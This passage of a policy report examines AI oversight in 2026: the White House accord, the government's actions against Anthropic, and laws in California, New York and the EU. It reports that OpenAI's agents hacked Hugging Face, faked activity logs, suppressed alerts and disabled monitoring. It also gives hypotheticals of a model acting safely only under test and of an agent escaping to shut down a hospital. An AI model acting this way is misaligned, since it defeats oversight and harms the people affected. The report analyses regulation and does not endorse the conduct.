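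The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts voluntary rules as a first step, but warns that treating them as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

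Basu notes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at the company had already seen the danger, and an internal team of the kind the accord recommends would have helped only if the executives had to listen to it.

### The bill that failed the same day

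Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected. The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill, and nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

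Slower efforts to legislate had also run into difficulty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden the AI laws that states already had, in exchange for a federal power that didn't yet exist. By the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

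Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Its value would depend on whether it could issue orders to companies and whether the president could dismiss members who supported those orders.

### Following one objection upwards

An evaluator inside one of these companies might find signs, three weeks into a training run, that the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. She might think the company should pause the run until it understands why.

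1. She tells the engineers. They have seen something similar before, it turned out to be harmless, and they have a deadline. They thank her and carry on. The accord doesn't require them to give her a written answer.

2. She goes to the executive in charge of risk, who takes her seriously and speaks to the chief executive. A halt would cost a great deal and a competitor is about to release its next model. They add some monitoring and let the run continue.

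3. She reports to the board's safety committee, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes problems. Management tells the committee that the new monitoring has fixed this one. The directors are part-time and have no experts of their own, so they can't easily tell who is right. OpenAI's committee could at least delay the model's release, but its authority to stop a training run is uncertain. At Meta or SpaceX, the directors also know whose votes put them there.

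4. She considers telling the government. Her agreement with the company may forbid her to reveal details of an unreleased model. Even if it doesn't, federal law gives no agency a duty to investigate her complaint. State and European laws require companies to report certain incidents, but so far nothing has happened except a disagreement about risk.

5. She publishes what she can, or leaves, as Coxon did. Newspapers cover it for a few days and the company issues a polite reply. The training run finishes on schedule.

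Several people could have stopped the run, and none of them had to explain why they didn't. This can happen even if everyone is honest, and the engineers may be right. A bank examiner with a similar worry could have set a deadline at the second step, and her agency could have enforced it.

A company could fix part of this by contract, without waiting for Congress or its rivals. OpenAI could extend its 30-minute rule for severe alerts to formal objections from an embedded evaluator, with a few days for a written answer. If the company gave no adequate answer in time, the run would pause, and someone outside the company would have to agree before it restarted. The company would lose some days of computing if the objection was mistaken, but a company that wants outside scrutiny ought to be able to accept that.

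## The US government's interventions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the federal government twice used powers against Anthropic that no evaluator has. In February and March the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business after the company refused to lift two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two new models. These interventions are the best tests so far of whether decisions about the use and release of AI models are better left to a government than to a company's leader.

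### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding each strike. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see nor block the military's requests to Claude. The Department of Defense had accepted them when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and again in July 2025 when it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

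That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the government can already buy data about Americans' movements from commercial brokers, but it has never had enough staff to study everyone's. AI could remove that limit. A promise to obey the law therefore gives little protection against surveillance that the law doesn't yet address.

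On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

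### The sanctions

In a social media post the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced, also on social media, that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced a firm that sold boots to the Army to stop using Claude for its payroll.

The formal decision followed on 3 March and rested entirely on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written after the announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with his warning about sabotage. In April the National Security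 Agency, which belongs to the Department of Defense, reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

### Two courts and two laws

The department had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252, from 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use.

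Lin blocked the sanctions in March and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. She held that the designation didn't meet the 2010 law's definition, that nothing in that law authorised Hegseth's boycott, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

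The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered only the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during a war with Iran that had begun on 28 February. It compared the risk of suspending the designation in wartime with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions for ever.

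The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the results differed largely because Congress had worded the two powers differently. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority thought the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin has the better evidence on the boycott, because a department that only wanted a more flexible supplier could have cancelled the contract. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalised for it.

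But if the majority is right about the motive, the ruling is more worrying for other suppliers, who now know that refusing a term can be enough to bring a designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the next supplier would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's interest in unpredictability also extends to other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, a description that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

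For now, the 2018 designation stands, and it keeps Claude out of the department's information systems, including those its contractors run. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott. The department said in September that it had stopped using the company's products. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

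### Early access and the withdrawal of Fable

On 2 June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to show the government their most capable models early. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers (Breaking Defense, 2026). An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. The White House pulled that draft in May after Trump worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

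The order expressly doesn't authorise any compulsory licence. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that it couldn't have created one anyway, because the president would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a secret letter to deny all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos available to the general public. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

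The letter used a power to tell a particular company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful for two reasons:

1. The main rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries, such as Russia and China. The letter covered every foreign national and did not say what military-intelligence use it feared.

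2. Someone who types a question into Claude receives an answer, but never receives the model. Commerce's own rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside export control, and say that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Commerce doesn't treat ordinary software as released just because a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer its source code, and copying a model through its answers seems comparable.

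No court settled the question before the models returned. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

### OpenAI's limited release

The government didn't need even a doubtful legal theory to limit the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to its request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first release the model only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become the "long-term default" but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release. Because the government hadn't issued an order, there was no decision for anyone to appeal.

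In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI did not formally need permission, but it was deciding whether to refuse a government that had taken a competitor's best public model off the market two weeks earlier.

This judgement crosses party lines. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), though he and the foundation had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

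Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a suspicion that the Fable ban was another way of hurting Anthropic. The feud makes this possible, but two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back its model, even though OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. Fear of what hackers or foreign armies could do with such models explains both decisions better. Politics may still explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order without warning.

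| Intervention | Legal basis | Reasons given | Who could appeal | Probable concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott of Anthropic, 27 February | None, according to Lin | A social media post | Anthropic, which won | Politics |
| Supply-chain designations, 3 March | Laws of 2010 and 2018, of which only the second held up | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after it sued | Anthropic, in two courts | Policy on military use, mixed with politics |
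| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, 12 June | Export rules, on a doubtful reading | A secret letter, which Bloomberg published four days later | Anthropic or its users, on narrow grounds | Security |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | None needed for a request | No formal decision | Nobody | Security |

None of the four interventions was about whether people could lose control of an AI system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the June order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, continuing a shift away from making AI follow human values. The order also concerns models approaching release, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

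### The framework nobody may read

Officials finished the early-access framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The open questions Conner lists include which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments.

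Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. It had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and for records of the legal authority behind the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its case. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of records. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.

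Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the exact hacking abilities that worry the National Security Agency would help anyone trying to stay just below the threshold. But it's hard to see how an enemy could use the name of the statute the government relies on, or an explanation of how a company can object. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike, and a company can't tell whether officials are following their own rules.

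### The argument from a democratic mandate

When Hegseth denounced Anthropic, he said that "unelected tech executives" must not decide the fate of the armed forces. A more careful version of the argument is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A government also answers to courts and a legislature, and it can bind every company at once. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

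Thayer (2026) raises a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Few people who like Anthropic's two limits would want a supplier's chief executive to have the last word if the company's terms forbade the military to use its model in defence of Taiwan.

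This supports the department's right to buy from somebody else, which Lin said nobody disputed. It would also support an act of Congress settling when the military may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a human decision. It gives much less support to what the government did. A company that refuses to sell on certain terms has no veto over the military as long as other companies will sell, as OpenAI did the same day. Voters also elected the Congress that limited the 2010 law to adversaries, so an official who stretches such a law to reach a domestic critic is using a power that the voters' representatives chose not to grant.

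### The argument that discretion only moves the problem

Officials have their own reasons to misjudge a risk. They face elections, fight wars and hold grudges. The administration wanted Claude without limits in February, and in May it was also worried about slowing American companies down. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. Hinton's complaint in December 2025 that Trump penalises companies that don't do what he wants seemed to be a general impression, but the Pentagon's actions two months later were a good example of it. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against him.

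A future president could use the same powers against companies that today's president favours. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A company facing such interventions will reasonably put as much effort into pleasing officials as into making its models safe.

The government was still more answerable than Anthropic in one important way. Anthropic could sue it, and within 17 days a judge had blocked the worst of the sanctions. Officials had to produce their memo and defend it in public. Outsiders have no comparable way to make Amodei defend a decision to release a model. But the courts' protection was strongest where Congress had defined the government's power narrowly, weaker under the broad 2018 law, and absent when officials only made requests.

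### Rules that would help

Lawmakers could keep the government's authority to stop a dangerous model while limiting officials' discretion. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants compulsory incident reports, a power to investigate, and "well-defined government response capabilities, in place before the next major incident". Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) should include free-speech protections, even though it's unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set a useful precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), ruling that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there.

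A law built on that model could have five main rules:

1. Congress names one agency that may stop a model, and defines the dangers that justify it. They should include loss of control as well as hacking.
2. The agency gives written reasons. It publishes them except for details that would help an attacker, which it shows to a judge and to the relevant committees of Congress.
3. An emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 14 days unless the agency persuades a judge to extend it.
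4. The same tests apply to every developer, and an informal request counts as an order, so that a company or its customers can challenge it.
5. No department may use its purchasing power to punish a company for its public statements or for declining a contract.

Under these rules, Commerce could still have withdrawn Fable on 12 June. By 26 June it would have had to either let the model return or show a judge what the model could do and why a narrower restriction wouldn't work. OpenAI's customers could have asked for the reasons behind the limits on GPT-5.6. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and hired OpenAI, but it couldn't have required the boot-maker to change its payroll software.

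Judges often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did, and they know little about AI, so a review every two weeks could become a formality. That makes the definitions in the first rule especially important, because the same facts about Claude fell under the 2018 law but not the 2010 one. The agency would also need experts who don't depend on the companies, and a head the president couldn't easily fire for an unwelcome decision. Congress may not be able to protect the head in this way, because the Supreme Court has taken a broad view of the president's power to fire senior officials.

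## Laws that bind developers: California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act set out in advance developers' duties and the penalties for breaching them, unlike the secret letter and the informal request that Anthropic and OpenAI received from Washington in June. But the duties fall almost entirely on the company rather than the person who runs it, and only the European law lets a regulator take a model off the market because it is dangerous.

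### Three laws and their duties

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. Most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

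The company still writes its own framework, and may loosen it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February, and still comply with SB 53. The law mainly penalizes companies for breaking rules that are still in their frameworks. For example, OpenAI apparently broke a promise to update its Preparedness Framework in time, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million if that promise is part of the framework that SB 53 covers.

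New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions and duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to make and enforce rules. The legislature had originally passed a tougher bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

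The EU's AI Act applies more widely than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did that summer, must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

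| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed or used in New York | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | A summary of its training data; under the code, summaries of its safety documents where needed |
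| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

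The regulators' powers differ more than the developers' duties do. California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents or inspect a company. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk.

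### A late report from a company with $50 billion in revenue

Suppose that in March 2027 a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue finds that one of its AI agents has escaped its control and shut down the computers of a hospital in Lyon. A patient has died, but the hospital is running again, so nobody else is in immediate danger. The company sells the model behind the agent in California, New York and France. On 1 March it understands what happened, but it tells no authority until 31 March because it is negotiating a large contract.

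All three laws require a report, since the company lost control of a model and somebody died.

| Law | Report due | How late | Maximum fine for one violation | Share of yearly revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 16 March | 15 days | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | 4 March | 27 days | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
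| RAISE Act, later violation | 4 March | 27 days | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act and its code | 11 March | 20 days | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

If the contract brings in $50 million in profit and an early report would have lost it, the company keeps most of that profit even after paying the maximum fine in both American states. The European maximum of $1.5 billion equals the maximum fines for 1,500 violations of SB 53. The Commission must set fines in proportion to the offence, so the fine for one late report would probably be far smaller, but a company can't count on that.

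The reporting deadlines also start at different points. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" it. California's rule may therefore reward a company for investigating slowly.

The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Those rules wouldn't require the company to explain why its safeguards failed or who decided to run the agent.

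### What reaches the chief executive

Neither American law requires the chief executive or the board to approve the safety framework. A company must describe its "internal governance practices", but it decides what they are. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a chief executive lied about a model's dangers, the state could fine the company, at its shareholders' expense, whereas a chief executive who knowingly certifies false financial accounts risks prison.

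New York requires a disclosure statement identifying the developer's major owners. A privately held company must name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, but the threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. If "interest" means ownership rather than votes, the statement needn't name Zuckerberg or Musk, since neither owns half of the company he controls.

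The European code comes closest to imposing a duty on leaders. Its signatories promise to make members of the management body responsible for overseeing and managing systemic risk, and to give them the resources to do it. A regulator would at least know whom to question, but the company would still pay any fine.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for staff who believe the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Every quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An executive who received such a report would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told.

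### Who can stop a release

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model's release. New York forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details rather than safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, according to PRIA's summary of the law, *New York S 8828*. At that rate, a company could ignore the requirement for a year for $365,000, unless a court intervened.

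The AI Office, in contrast, can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. This power normally applies after release, because nobody has to approve a model before it goes on sale. It also covers only the EU market, so the company could go on selling the model in America and using it in its own research. The Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. If the worst danger comes from a model inside the company, as it did at OpenAI in July, taking that model off the European market would not remove that danger.

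### Protection for people who report a danger

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger. It also bans contracts that would prevent these disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

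This protection is strong, but it covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but a company can create a catastrophic risk without breaking the law. SB 53 usually wouldn't protect an embedded evaluator either, because the company wouldn't be their employer. It also doesn't protect anyone for going to a newspaper, though much of the public learned about conduct at OpenAI through such disclosures.

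New York's final text has no whistleblower chapter, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances protects people who go public. It is doubtful that the directive would help an engineer employed in San Francisco much.

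### Why the Hugging Face attack triggered no report

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why this was likely. California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a billion dollars of damage. For the remaining one, all of these conditions must hold:

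1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and not deception. In July nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. It later emerged that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the first condition much easier to satisfy. The official had answered more than two weeks before OpenAI published its full technical report. The third condition is still debatable, because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage.

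The definition requires a company to determine whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous before it owes anyone a report, but a government needs the report to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that were unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a security failure. The Hugging Face attack would have met all three criteria. The EU's code might also have covered it, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the exemption for research makes that less certain.

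Secrecy makes it hard to judge how the law is working. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This seems much closer to the kind of deception SB 53 describes, but the public can't find out whether the company reported it, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

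A stricter bill, SB 1047, might have done better. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so and has an obvious interest in being right, but the audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a legal right to examine its safety practices. The shutdown requirement would probably have mattered less, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the tests in June and decided not to.

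### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the state's unfair competition law, which forbids deceptive business practices, and the old law of public nuisance, which normally deals with problems such as polluted rivers. It does not rely on SB 53's penalties.

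Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its tests were secure. The signs OpenAI's staff saw in May and June support much of his argument. The complaint also alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

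According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since a "loss of control" could be anything from a trivial breach of instructions to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI knew how serious each one was, but the public did not. Even the total was established only through a formal investigation, and an incident-reporting law ought to produce that sort of information without one.

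OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had break-ins, which may be a reason to sue them too, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions.

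The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two defendants a total of $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. If a million Californians were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, more than the EU could fine the company in the example above.

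A court order could matter more than the money. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI end the practices that created the danger, which could include testing hacking agents without adequate isolation. A century-old nuisance rule may therefore give California authority over internal tests, which its new AI law doesn't. But the suit came four months after the attack, and cases like this can take years.

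The complaint names no executive, but in June Florida sued both OpenAI and Altman over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. If Florida wins its claim against Altman, he will have been held liable under consumer law, though none of the three AI laws can fine him. The claim will be hard to prove, since the state has to connect Altman's own conduct to the harm and not merely show that he was in charge.

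Four advocacy organisations asked for much more on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the court to halt further development. Their complaint lists incidents including access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The request is probably too broad for most judges. California also requires private plaintiffs under this law to show that they lost money or property, which an advocacy group may struggle to do.

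### Washington against the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president can't override a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A draft that would have overridden state laws in exchange for a federal power to block models got no further than talks.

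Both states prepared for a legal challenge. New York limited its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which makes it harder to argue that New York is regulating the whole country. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state may let developers report under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead.

A less obvious weakness of SB 53 is that it doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon might therefore be able to release a company from part of the law by writing a conflicting term into a contract, without a vote in Congress or a ruling from a judge.

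There is a good argument for a single national law. Dangerous models can cause harm across state borders, states have little expertise in national security, and companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley who opposed SB 1047, still says that AI should be regulated at the federal level. These are reasons to pass a federal law before overriding state laws. Overriding state laws first would leave developers with voluntary promises and any informal requests from the White House.

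### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under all three laws, the first test is how much computing power went into a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the test should instead be how much a company spends on AI research and development, with a threshold of perhaps $1 billion a year. The law would then cover the company's behavior as a whole.

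Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Training computation used to be a fair guide to what a model could do. It is becoming a worse one, because developers can also improve a model by giving it more time to think or by training it on another model's answers.
2. Many of the dangers don't come from one model on the day of its release. They come from how a company protects its secrets, uses its systems internally and responds to warnings.
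3. Only a few companies work at the frontier, and their spending is fairly easy to measure.
4. So a law aimed at those companies would cover more of the danger and leave nearly everyone else alone.

Bank supervisors already work this way. They look at whether the bank as a whole takes sensible risks and whether anyone inside it can say no, rather than licensing each loan. A similar AI supervisor could have examined OpenAI's internal tests even though the main model had not been released.

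A small company might build something dangerous cheaply, particularly by copying what the large ones have discovered, and a spending threshold would miss it until it was too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could also cover a large firm that spends billions on harmless AI, though the law could exempt such firms. Neither problem seems fatal, because legislators could keep a test based on a model's abilities as a backstop for small developers and regulate the largest companies whatever they build.

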